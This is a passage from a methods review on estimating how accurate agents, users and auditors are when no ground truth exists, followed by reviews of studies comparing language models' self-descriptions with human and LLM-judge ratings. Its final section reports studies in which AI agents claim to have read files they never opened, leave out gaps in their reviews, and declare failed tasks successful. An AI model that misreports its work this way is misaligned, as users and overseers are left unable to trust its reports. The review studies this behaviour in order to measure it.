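The other two pairs follow the same rule. With V for the auditor's verdict, cov(A,V) is .0571 and cov(P,V) is .1020. Multiplying the two covariances that involve the agent and dividing by the one that doesn't makes the other sources' accuracies cancel:

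J(A)² = cov(A,P) × cov(A,V) / [p(1 − p) × cov(P,V)] = .0336 × .0571 / (.24 × .1020) ≈ .0784

The square root is .28, as it should be. The same calculation gives .50 for the participant and .85 for the auditor.

This calculation used the prevalence, .60, which a researcher may not know. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, obtain it from how the three sources vary together. For each session, a researcher can code each source's answer as 1 or 0, subtract that source's average, and multiply the three results. The average of these products equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)J(A)J(P)J(V). Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances removes the J terms and leaves (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which depends only on the prevalence. In the example this ratio is −.408, which corresponds to a prevalence of .60.

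The last step is to calculate each source's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the source's overall share of "done" answers plus (1 − p)J, which for the agent is .868 + .4 × .28 = .98. Specificity is the remaining share of answers plus pJ, which for the agent is .132 + .6 × .28 = .30.

A second solution fits the data equally well. The formulas give the square of J, so every J could be negative. In the example, the same eight totals would result if only 40% of sessions succeeded and all three sources tended to report the opposite of what happened. The auditor would then have a sensitivity of .05 and a specificity of .10. Jaffe and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that most of the sources do better than chance, which is usually a safe assumption.

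The method also fails if one source carries no information, as with Advani's two agent designs that always recorded success. Such an agent has a J of zero and no covariance with the other sources, so a study that includes it has only two informative sources, which is too few. An agent that nearly always claims success causes a milder version of this problem, because its covariances are small and chance variation can easily obscure them.

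### When the participant believes the agent

So far, the example has assumed that each source makes its mistakes independently. In practice, participants often learn the outcome from the agent. To reflect this, we change only the 400 failed sessions, so that participants say "done" in 55% of the failures where the agent claimed success and in 5% of those where it did not. Since the agent claims success in 70% of failures, participants still say "done" in .70 × .55 + .30 × .05 = 40% of them, and every source is as accurate as before.

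The agent and the participant now agree more often, and their covariance rises from .0336 to .0756. The other two covariances do not change. If the researcher knows the prevalence and applies the formula, the agent's J comes out as .42 instead of .28 and the participant's as .75 instead of .50, both too high by a factor of 1.5. The auditor's J comes out as .57 instead of .85, too low by the same factor, because the inflated covariance is in the denominator of its formula.

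With the prevalence fixed at .60, the agent's estimated sensitivity in this case is 1.04. The researcher would have a warning that something is wrong, because an agent can't recognise more than 100% of successes. But a researcher who also has to estimate the prevalence gets no such warning.

| | Truth | Estimate with prevalence known | Estimate with prevalence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | .60 | .60 (given) | .77 |
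| Agent: sensitivity / specificity | .98 / .30 | 1.04 / .38 | .98 / .51 |
| Participant: sensitivity / specificity | .90 / .60 | 1.00 / .75 | .90 / .98 |
| Auditor: sensitivity / specificity | .90 / .95 | .79 / .78 | .71 / .95 |

The figures in the last column are all possible and reproduce the eight observed totals exactly, but they are badly wrong. They show the agent finishing 77% of its jobs when it actually finishes 60%, and they make the participant look like the best judge of the three.

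The solution wrongly treats about 171 failed sessions as successes. In those sessions, the agent and the participant said "done" about as often as they do in real successes, so the model cannot separate the two groups. The auditor correctly rejected nearly all of these failed sessions, but the model counts the rejections as missed successes, which lowers the auditor's estimated sensitivity to .71.

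The effect on single sessions is worse. In 199 sessions, the agent and the participant now say "done" and the auditor disagrees. About 27% of these sessions were really done, but the fitted model estimates 99%.

Parisi and colleagues analyse this kind of situation as a cartel, a group of sources that follows some target other than the truth. They had malicious advisers in mind, but the algebra also applies to sources without malice. For example, a participant who relies on the agent's closing message is following whether the agent said it had finished. In a large panel, a cartel leaves a second pattern in the covariances that an analyst can detect. Three sources have only three covariances, which a single pattern can fit perfectly, so the analyst may not be able to detect a cartel.

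Walter and Irwig report on three radiologists who read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lung. In a latent class analysis, the first and third readers missed an estimated 24% and 25% of cases, and the second missed 36%. The second reader may have been less accurate, or, as Walter and Irwig note, the first and third may have shared errors, which would have made the second look worse by comparison. These two explanations are hard to separate. The estimates were also imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about one man in 20 had the condition.

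Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated shared errors among three and four observers and usually found the same bias as in the example, with the observers who shared errors appearing more accurate than they were and the independent ones less accurate. Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997) found that the bias was often fairly small but could be serious when a condition is rare and the tests often report it falsely. An agent that rarely succeeds but usually claims success is such a case.

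### What a fourth source can test

With a fourth source, a researcher can compare the observed patterns with those that independent errors would produce. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured how well such checks work in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated 504,000 data sets with four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors among people who had the disease. Three common checks detected something wrong in only 65% to 74% of the fitted models.

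The checks were much worse at finding its source. They flagged the first two tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent of each other, 50% to 65% of the time. The model had usually overestimated the first pair's accuracy, so their agreement no longer looked surprising and the misfit appeared elsewhere. Adjusting the model for dependence between the third and fourth tests would therefore correct the wrong pair. The median overestimate of the first two tests' sensitivity was 9 percentage points, and in the worst 2.5% of cases the overestimate was about 40 points or more.

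Researchers can easily add a fourth source by running another LLM judge, but that judge may share errors with the others. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much training data and so many training methods that their errors could depend on one another in any way. Without independence, Dawid and Skene's method no longer gives a single answer, and researchers can only find a range that contains the true value. In the example, the auditor marks 56% of sessions as done. If a researcher assumes that the auditor is wrong in at most 10% of sessions, the true share must lie between 46% and 66%, however the three sources' errors are related.

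Some researchers still apply the original method to panels of LLM judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) assumes that the judges' errors are independent and uses the method to identify verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The study also scores each panel by how evenly its votes are split, but notes that a unanimously wrong panel gets the same score as a unanimously right one.

### Ratings on a scale

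The same algebra works for graded ratings, such as scores for an agent's caution. Suppose each source's rating is the sum of a common factor, which all three pick up to some degree, and an error of its own. A source's loading is the correlation between its ratings and the common factor. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two sources is the product of their loadings, so r12 is loading 1 times loading 2. The squared loading of the first source is then

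(loading 1)² = r12 × r13 / r23

For example, Campbell and Fiske report assertiveness ratings of trainee psychologists by the trainees themselves, their teammates and staff. The squared loading for self-ratings is .48 (self with staff) × .46 (self with teammates) / .71 (staff with teammates) = .31, so the loading is .56. The loadings are .82 for teammates' ratings and .86 for staff ratings.

However, the staff had seen the other two sets of ratings, which may have raised the correlations of their own ratings with both. If both correlations rose in the same proportion, the formula would overstate the staff's loading but leave the other two correct, because the inflation cancels out of those calculations. If the staff had relied mostly on the teammates' ratings, the teammates' loading would also be too high, and the self-ratings' loading would be too low.

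Three correlations also allow one check. No loading can exceed 1, and r13 × r23 equals r12 multiplied by the square of the third source's loading. So if there is one common factor and no loading is negative,

r12 ≥ r13 × r23

If an auditor's ratings correlate at .60 with an agent's self-ratings and at .50 with participants' ratings, the self-ratings and participants' ratings should correlate at .30 or more with each other. If they correlated at only .10, the auditor's squared loading would have to be .60 × .50 / .10 = 3, which is impossible. The auditor's score might mix two qualities, one reflected in the agent's self-ratings and the other in participants' ratings. In a small sample, chance alone could produce a minor violation of the .30 minimum.

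The check requires only three published correlations, so anyone can apply it to existing comparisons of models' self-descriptions with human and judge ratings. Passing it is weak evidence, because an error shared by the agent and the participant raises r12 and makes the condition easier to meet. A high loading also doesn't mean that a source is accurate, because the common factor is whatever the three sources share, which could be an impression that the agent sounds careful.

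### Modelling the shared error or checking some sessions

One remedy is to add the shared error to the model. This raises the number of unknowns to eight, but data from three sources still supply only seven numbers. In the example, a prevalence of .60 with shared errors produces exactly the same table as a prevalence of .77 without them, so we could not tell which is correct by collecting more data of the same kind.

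*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* states that a standard solution needs at least four tests. With fewer, the paper combines the data with prior beliefs about the tests, and warns that the results then depend strongly on those beliefs. A researcher who used this approach with an agent, a participant and an auditor would have to guess in advance how easily participants are misled, and the answer would largely reflect that guess.

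Even with enough sources, the analyst has to know which of them share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data based on real sets of four or five medical tests. In one set, two of the HIV tests detect closely related antibodies, so there is a biological reason to expect them to share errors. Models that included the correct pairs of tests with shared errors did much better than models that assumed independence, although their performance varied, probably because the samples were too small. When the researchers used an automatic search to find the pairs, it did reasonably well if the shared errors occurred only among people with the disease. With more complex patterns, the calculation often failed to converge on an answer.

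Assuming that the wrong pairs of reports share errors can matter as much as ignoring shared errors altogether. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, warn that different assumptions about shared errors can give inconsistent estimates of accuracy, and that researchers rarely compare these assumptions thoroughly. Studies of agents have an advantage because their design often makes the most likely source of a shared error obvious. If participants see the agent's closing message, the model should allow for shared errors between their reports and the agent's, and this should be decided before anyone looks at the data.

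The other remedy is to establish the truth for some of the sessions, for instance by inspecting the final state of every file and account the agent touched. In the shared-error example, a random check of 100 sessions would put the success rate near 60%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points, which would rule out the model's estimate of 77%. Checking the disputed sessions is even more efficient. If someone verified 20 of the 199 sessions in which the auditor disagreed with the other two, the fitted model would predict that nearly all 20 were done, but only about five would be.

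But checking only the disputed sessions would miss failures that all three sources reported as done. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the medical equivalent, in which doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only for people with at least one positive result. In the example, all three sources reported 484 sessions as done, and about eight of those had failed. A researcher would have to verify roughly 60 of the 484 to expect to find one failure.

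A better plan is to verify a random sample of sessions within each of the eight patterns. For each pattern, the researcher multiplies the share of sampled sessions in which the task was found to be done by the total number of sessions with that pattern. Adding up the results estimates the total number of successes without assuming independence. The researcher can verify more of the disputed sessions, as long as the calculation still weights each pattern by its total number of sessions.

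Verification takes time, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If a random sample contains 40 failed sessions and an auditor's true specificity is .95, the estimate of that specificity will have a standard error of about .03. The verification also has to be more accurate than the sources it grades. Hui and Walter point out that treating an imperfect standard as perfect makes a new test look worse than it is. If the researcher in the first version of the example took the auditor's verdicts as the truth, the participant's specificity would appear to be .53 instead of .60, and the agent's would appear to be .26 instead of .30.

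## Experiments comparing models' self-descriptions with human and judge ratings

Researchers test a language model's description of its own character by comparing it with the impressions of people who read the model's answers or talk to it, and sometimes with the ratings of other language models. The most detailed of these comparisons, in Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, found that people and LLM judges broadly agreed about how 25 models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions mostly matched neither group's ratings.

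### A questionnaire written for language models

Most earlier studies gave models personality questionnaires designed for people. A mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour could mean that the model had described itself badly or that the questions made no sense for it. To rule out the second explanation, Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as agreeing with users, refusing requests, hedging and apologising. The model rated 240 statements from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 items described a situation and offered four possible responses.

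Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers, giving each model each of 240 statements 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together, then sorted 100 of the statements into five groups, or factors. After reading the statements in each group, Contreras named the factors responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Choosing five took some judgement, because the rule fixed before the study began had produced 19 factors, many of them too small to interpret.

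The models' self-reports were highly reliable, though not necessarily valid. Factor scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher with scores from the other 15.

To compare the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 prompts in the style of an ordinary user, four for each factor. In one, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell, which the model can answer briefly or at length. In another, the user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, which shows whether the model defers to a bad plan. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses in total.

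Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated these samples, but none rated models from its own developer. 151 people recruited online also rated 300 of the samples. Judges and people scored the same five statements, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. The people read finished exchanges and never talked to a model themselves, so they were human auditors, and the study has no participant reports.

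### How much noise the human ratings contained

People who rated the same answer often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the human ratings were mostly noise, even a perfectly accurate self-report would fail to match them.

However, the comparison with self-reports used each model's average rating, which is less noisy than a single rating. Contreras measured the reliability of these averages by randomly splitting each model's ratings (typically 37) into two halves and correlating the two sets of 25 averages. This correlation understates the reliability of the full set because each average uses only half the ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation of r between the halves to 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of .18 implies a reliability of about .31 for the full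 set.

Reliability limits how high a correlation can go:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of human ratings)

For verbosity, this limit is .56. The observed correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .40, so the corrected estimate is .40 / .56 = .71. The results for all five factors were:

| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Self–human correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
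|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | .31 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .50 | .10 | .14 |
| Guardedness | .62 | −.14 | −.18 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .40 | .71 |

Averaged over the five factors, the models' self-reports correlated at .09 with people's ratings and at .13 with the judges' ratings. People's and judges' ratings correlated at .51 with each other, which shows that they reflected real differences between the models that accurate self-reports could have matched.

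With only 25 models, each observed correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±.35 to ±.45. Dividing by the limit enlarges the correlation and its margin of error by the same factor, so the correction does not make the estimates more certain. None of the five self–human correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

These figures also replace an earlier set. In the first version of the paper, Contreras did not reverse-score some items before averaging them, so the factor scores mixed items that pointed in opposite directions. Correcting this raised the average self–human correlation from −.01 to .09 and removed a positive result for guardedness. The main conclusion still held, but the claim about responsiveness became weaker.

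### Verbosity and guardedness

Verbosity is the only factor on which self-reports showed much sign of matching people's impressions. When Contreras compared the models separately on each of the 20 prompts, the correlation between the two was positive on 13 and averaged .22, a result unlikely to be due to chance.

Much of the .40 correlation comes from one model. GPT-5.4 Nano rated itself 3.7 standard deviations below the average for verbosity, and people also rated it the least verbose of the 25 models. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from .20 to .47.

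Self-reported verbosity was also a poor guide to the length of a model's answers, correlating at only .12 with word count. It correlated somewhat more strongly with the number of disclaimers (.26) and offers of further help (.35), which many items in the scale cover instead of length. The judges seem to have rated verbosity mostly by length, since their ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

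The mismatch on guardedness is harder to attribute to unreliable ratings. People's guardedness ratings were the most reliable of the five and correlated at .63 with the judges' ratings, but the models' self-reports had a slight negative correlation with people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

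Self-reports may have matched people's ratings better on the four prompts written to test guardedness, such as a request for a realistic thriller scene about getting a fake driving licence. The correlation there was .35, but each model had only six to nine ratings on those prompts, and the margin of error included zero. On the equivalent prompts for responsiveness, the correlation was −.42 even though the human ratings had no measurable reliability, which shows how easily such small subsets can produce large correlations.

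Vazire's model of self-knowledge predicts that self-ratings and observer ratings will agree well on traits that are easy to see and not especially flattering. Verbosity fits that prediction, but guardedness doesn't, even though observers agreed with one another more about guardedness than about the other four traits.

### When self-reports match the judges but not people

Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human participants' ratings. The participants' and judges' ratings still correlated at .59.

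If all three sources picked up the same quality and made independent errors, the self–human correlation should be at least the product of the other two, as the algebra for three ratings requires. That product is .53 × .59 = .31 (.32 in the paper, which uses unrounded figures), well above the observed .18. The same algebra gives the judges' squared loading, which can't exceed 1:

(judges' loading)² = .53 × .59 / .18 ≈ 1.74

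Taken at face value, this means that the judges and the self-reports have something in common that people's ratings lack.

Random noise in the human ratings would not produce this result by itself. It would shrink the self–human and human–judge correlations by the same proportion, which cancels out when the formula divides one by the other.

Chance is a more serious alternative explanation for the pattern. Contreras repeatedly resampled the 25 models and recalculated how far the self–human correlation fell below the minimum expected if all three sources measured a single quality. The estimate was −.14, with a 95% interval from −.36 to +.07. The interval includes zero, so the sources may still have measured a single quality. A direct comparison of .53 with .18 gave a p-value of .042, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of five factors. The results suggest that self-reports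 and judges share a bias but do not establish it. The uncorrected version of the paper reported a self–human correlation of only .04, and in it Contreras said the pattern could not be reconciled with a single quality.

Another reason for caution is that the scores the paper lists for each model do not reproduce the published correlations. On responsiveness, the listed scores give a correlation of about .24 between self-reports and judges and .10 between people and judges, which would leave no violation. Contreras may have aggregated the judges' scores differently for the list.

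If the shared bias is real, its cause is unknown. One possible explanation is that judges give higher ratings to long, enthusiastic, heavily formatted answers, and that models which write this way also describe themselves as responsive. Contreras tested this by controlling for word count, formatting and exclamation marks. The self–judge correlation rose from .53 to .67, which counts against the explanation. Contreras suggests instead that training gives judges and the models they rate a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, but nobody has tested this yet.

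Even as a possibility, this matters for anyone who checks a questionnaire against LLM judges alone. A developer who checked responsiveness this way would see a correlation of .53 and might conclude that the models' self-reports were accurate, because only the human ratings gave a reason to doubt it.

### Other explanations for the gap

The weak correlations might reflect how models answer questionnaires more than what they know about themselves. Contreras's own data support this explanation. The 240 statements and the 60 scenarios both asked models to describe themselves and covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour, but a model's scores on the two formats were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Contreras acknowledges that the survey format may prompt models to answer differently from how they chat.

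The scoring of the items strengthens the objection. Disagreeing with any of the 29 retained responsiveness items or 26 retained deference items raises the score for that factor, while the 45 retained items for the other factors raise the score when the model agrees. A model can raise its responsiveness score both by denying that it treats instructions as a starting point and by denying that it follows them exactly. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will score as unresponsive and undeferential, but also as bold, guarded and wordy.

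The strongest correlations among the self-report scores are in the directions such a habit would produce. Responsiveness correlated at −.63 with boldness and +.43 with deference, and deference correlated at −.64 with guardedness. Contreras found gaps of at most 0.22 points between forward- and reverse-worded items within a factor, but acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have made the scales look more consistent than they are. To the extent that the scores reflect that tendency, it is unsurprising that they failed to predict behaviour.

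The factor names may also suggest more than the items measure. A model scores low on deference partly by agreeing that it uses encouraging language and organises its answers in expected formats, whereas the raters judged whether the model deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement. The questionnaire and the raters may therefore have measured different traits, even though writing the items specifically for language models rules out the objection that the questions came from human psychology.

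The sample of behaviour was also narrow. Contreras took the 20 prompts from an earlier pool and reassigned them to the five factors after the analysis, so some may have given models little chance to show the relevant trait. These limits probably aren't the whole explanation, because people and judges found enough in the answers to agree about most traits.

The 25 models were not fully independent. Several developers contributed three or four models each, and related models share training data and methods, so the effective sample is smaller than 25. Dropping any one developer did not reverse any of the correlations of .20 or more. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40, the figure for verbosity, would take about 50 models.

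Given these objections, the result is fairly strong evidence that this questionnaire cannot replace observing a model. It is much weaker evidence that models lack accurate information about their own behaviour, because other ways of asking might elicit that information.

### Chatbots with assigned personalities

Unlike Contreras's raters, the people who gave ratings in an earlier experiment, *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), had used the chatbots they judged. The researchers built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o by instructing each one to be extremely high or extremely low on one of the Big Five personality traits. The instruction consisted of five adjectives, such as "energetic" or "unenergetic". Each chatbot also had one of five jobs, including interviewing candidates, planning trips and supporting people in distress.

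The researchers then recruited 500 participants and assigned each to one chatbot. Each participant completed a task with the chatbot over several turns, then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire and filled in another about the quality of the interaction. The chatbots answered three personality questionnaires about themselves.

The three questionnaires agreed closely with one another, with average correlations of .85 to .88. Agreement with participants was much weaker:

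| Trait | Average self–participant correlation |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 |
| Neuroticism | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 |
| Openness | .23 |
| Extraversion | .20 |

Among the job interviewers, chatbots told to be extraverted rated their own extraversion at an average of 4.86 out of 5, and those told to be introverted rated theirs at 1.32. Participants barely noticed the difference, giving the two groups average ratings of 3.70 and 3.40. They noticed the difference in agreeableness far more, rating the agreeable interviewers at 4.20 and the disagreeable ones at 1.57.

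The self-reports seem largely to have repeated the instructions. A chatbot with "extremely energetic" in its prompt can describe itself as energetic even if it showed no energy in conversation. The .58 for agreeableness is not evidence of self-knowledge either, because the instruction could have shaped both the questionnaire answers and the conversation, making them agree even if the chatbot had no information about how it behaved.

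The correlation also varied with the chatbot's task. For conscientiousness, it was .47 among public-service chatbots but −.03 among those offering social support. A questionnaire that the chatbot fills in outside the conversation can't reflect how its task limits or changes its behaviour.

Zou and colleagues describe these correlations as weak, but they are only slightly lower than those found for humans. The chatbots' correlations averaged .32, while a meta-analysis the researchers cite found an average of .36 between people's ratings of their own Big Five traits and other people's ratings of them. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers deliberately gave the chatbots extreme personalities, which tends to raise correlations. And since only one person met each chatbot, the researchers could not measure how well two users would have agreed about the same one. Some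 of the gap between the chatbots' self-reports and participants' ratings may therefore be noise in individual ratings, which Contreras could estimate.

Self-reports were also poor at predicting whether people had a good experience. Across the five tasks, no self-reported trait correlated at more than .19 with how participants rated the quality of the interaction. Participants' ratings of the agent's personality predicted this much better, correlating as high as .76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. But participants supplied both ratings, as clients did in the therapy trials, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of their personality ratings over self-reports.

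The study had no independent auditor. The closest substitute was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on the conversations and the participants' ratings. On average, its scores matched the participants' ratings better than the self-reports did. But because it was trained to predict those ratings, it could not serve as a check on them.

### Observer agents in place of self-reports

If self-reports mostly repeat the prompt, another model that sees only the conversation might give a better description. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, tested this with 100 GPT-4o agents, each assigned a level for all five traits. Every agent talked to 15 observer agents, which played its friends, relatives and colleagues in five everyday scenarios each. Afterwards, each agent rated itself on a 50-item questionnaire, with its personality instructions still in the prompt. The observers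 answered the same questionnaire about the agent, based only on the dialogues.

The self-reports correlated with the assigned personalities at .93 to .97, compared with .55 to .86 for the observers' average ratings. But the assigned personality is what the developer asked for, and the agent may have behaved differently, so the higher correlations don't show that the self-reports were more accurate.

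One agent, Ethan, was told to be as disagreeable as possible and rated his own agreeableness 1.7 out of 5. The observers gave him an average of 3.0. In the dialogue printed in the paper, he is cautious and apologetic, accepts a colleague's suggestion and never becomes hostile.

To find out which ratings were closer to human judgement, Huang and Hadfi asked people to read five dialogues and complete the questionnaire. Like Contreras's raters, these people had not taken part in any conversation. The correlations for GPT-4o were:

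| Trait | People and self-reports | People and observer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .22 | .42 |

The observers matched people's ratings clearly better than the self-reports did on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and very slightly worse on the other two traits. In similar tests with two other models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, the observers did better in nine of ten comparisons. Their actual scores were also closer to people's. For GPT-4o's agreeableness, the observers' scores differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.47 points, compared with 1.19 for the self-reports.

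This evidence is limited because the human comparison covered only 16 cases, with two raters each. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be statistically significant, and only four of the ten in the table do. The two raters agreed reasonably well on extraversion (.73) but poorly on openness (.31), the trait on which the self-reports appeared to do worst.

Huang and Hadfi found that observer ratings improved little beyond five to seven observers. However, they measured improvement by agreement with the assigned personality and the self-reports, not with people. The same model played every observer and the agent under study, so averaging the observers' ratings would not remove any errors they shared.

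The observers were also neither clearly participants nor clearly auditors. They took part in the conversations, as a user would, but they were software following a script about a friendship or a job, so their ratings can't show how a real user would have experienced the agent.

The experiment adds some support to the pattern Contreras found for responsiveness. On all five traits, the self-reports agreed more closely with the observer agents than with people. The correlation with observers was about .65 for openness and .85 to .90 for the other traits, while the correlation with people ranged from −.25 to .79. Part of that difference must come from comparing an average of 15 observers over 100 agents with an average of two people over 16 cases. The difference is negligible for extraversion (about .85 against .79) and largest for neuroticism and openness, the two traits on which the human raters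 agreed least with each other, so a larger human sample might shrink it considerably.

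## Comparing agents' reports of their work with the records

When an agent says it read a file, its tool calls show whether it did, whereas no record can settle how responsive or guarded a model is. Researchers have used records of agents' actions to measure how often agents misreport their work. In controlled tests, software or the researchers establish what happened, and no user takes part. Logs from working software developers also show how the user reacted, but they make it harder to establish what happened.

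### Claims to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews many files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review cloud infrastructure, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 documents. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and include a request to describe the scope of its review.

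Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line software, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models could each hold all the files for any task in memory at once, so lack of space does not explain why they left files unread.

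The researchers identified the lines that appear in only one file. They counted a file as touched if a tool returned at least one of its unique lines to the agent or to a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work). Seeing the file's name in a list did not count. The rule is generous because one line is enough for a whole file to count as touched. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, less than half of the lines were read.

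When a run missed at least one file, an LLM judge compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of missed files. The judge chose "admission" if the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete, "overclaim" if the agent explicitly claimed to have read files it had not touched, and "omission" if the agent did neither. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims misleading. In each set of files, they had also planted one to four defects that a careful reviewer should report.

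| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%), and 80.4% of their reports on those runs were misleading. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Omissions can be harder to spot because every statement in the report may be true. For example, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but left out that it had never opened 85 of them.

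How badly the agents did depends on how users interpret a report that doesn't say whether the review was complete. If only an explicit statement counts as a claim of full review, the agents made no such claim in 47% of incomplete runs, which is their specificity. If users assume a review is complete unless told otherwise, specificity falls to 20%. We can't calculate the matching sensitivity, because the researchers automatically labelled runs that touched every file, without checking what the agents had claimed.

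Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where defects were hard to find. But these agents warned their users that something might be missing. The comparison also pools five tasks of different difficulty, so the ratio of 1.8 partly reflects which tasks produced overclaims.

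A complete reading record shows that a text reached an agent, but not that the agent checked it. When the researchers gave a model only one defective proof, the model sometimes approved it, restating the faulty step in its correct form and reporting that it had checked the argument line by line.

Smyth and colleagues had the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same label every time in 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were between omission and overclaim, so the 80.4% total for the two labels varied less across repeats than the split between them. This consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. It prints quotations from 17 runs, but the researchers chose clear cases, and for three combinations of label and task they found no run clear enough to print. The finding that agents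 missed files in 67.9% of runs doesn't depend on the judge.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. When agents still missed files, they were less likely to disclose the gaps, and the share of these runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer runs missed any files (195 instead of 342), so misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs.

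These rates come from demanding reviews, and the researchers found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Claims to have finished the job

Other studies check only whether a task ended in the right state, which a program can often determine. Besides the customer-service runs, Advani examined 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. These agents wrote either "success" or "fail" to a database when they stopped, so nobody had to interpret their closing messages. They recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs, ranging from 70.1% on the hardest tasks to 88.2% on the easiest.

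The AppWorld agents used older models, such as GPT-4o. On the customer-service tasks, newer models varied widely in how often they falsely claimed success. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In about a fifth of all failures, the closing message was too ambiguous to classify. In the written reasoning from its failed runs, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

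*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operated a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks but claimed success on 331, including 64 that it had failed. Of the other seven failed runs, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but didn't use it in any of the 71 failed runs. A separate first stage of the system correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks before the agent started them.

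When the agent claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time, but it succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks, so a user learned almost nothing from the claim. The claims had a sensitivity of 92% (267 of 290) and a specificity of 10% (7 of 71), which gives a J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of about .02.

A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 32.1% of the same tasks, and its completion claims were right only 44.9% of the time. A user should trust its claims less, but each claim was more informative, because it raised the probability that the task had been solved by almost 13 percentage points. Comparing agents by how often their claims are right mixes up their ability with how well their reports distinguish success from failure.

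The stronger agent's record often contained signs of trouble that the agent did not report. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", then declared the task done. Similar remarks appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Part of this difference is explained by length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long and gave the agent more chances to make such remarks.

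Sometimes the environment misleads the agent. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal site and once on a site they had altered to cause a problem. An altered site might confirm a change without saving it. A competent user could notice and work around each problem, and a program scored each run on the site's final data.

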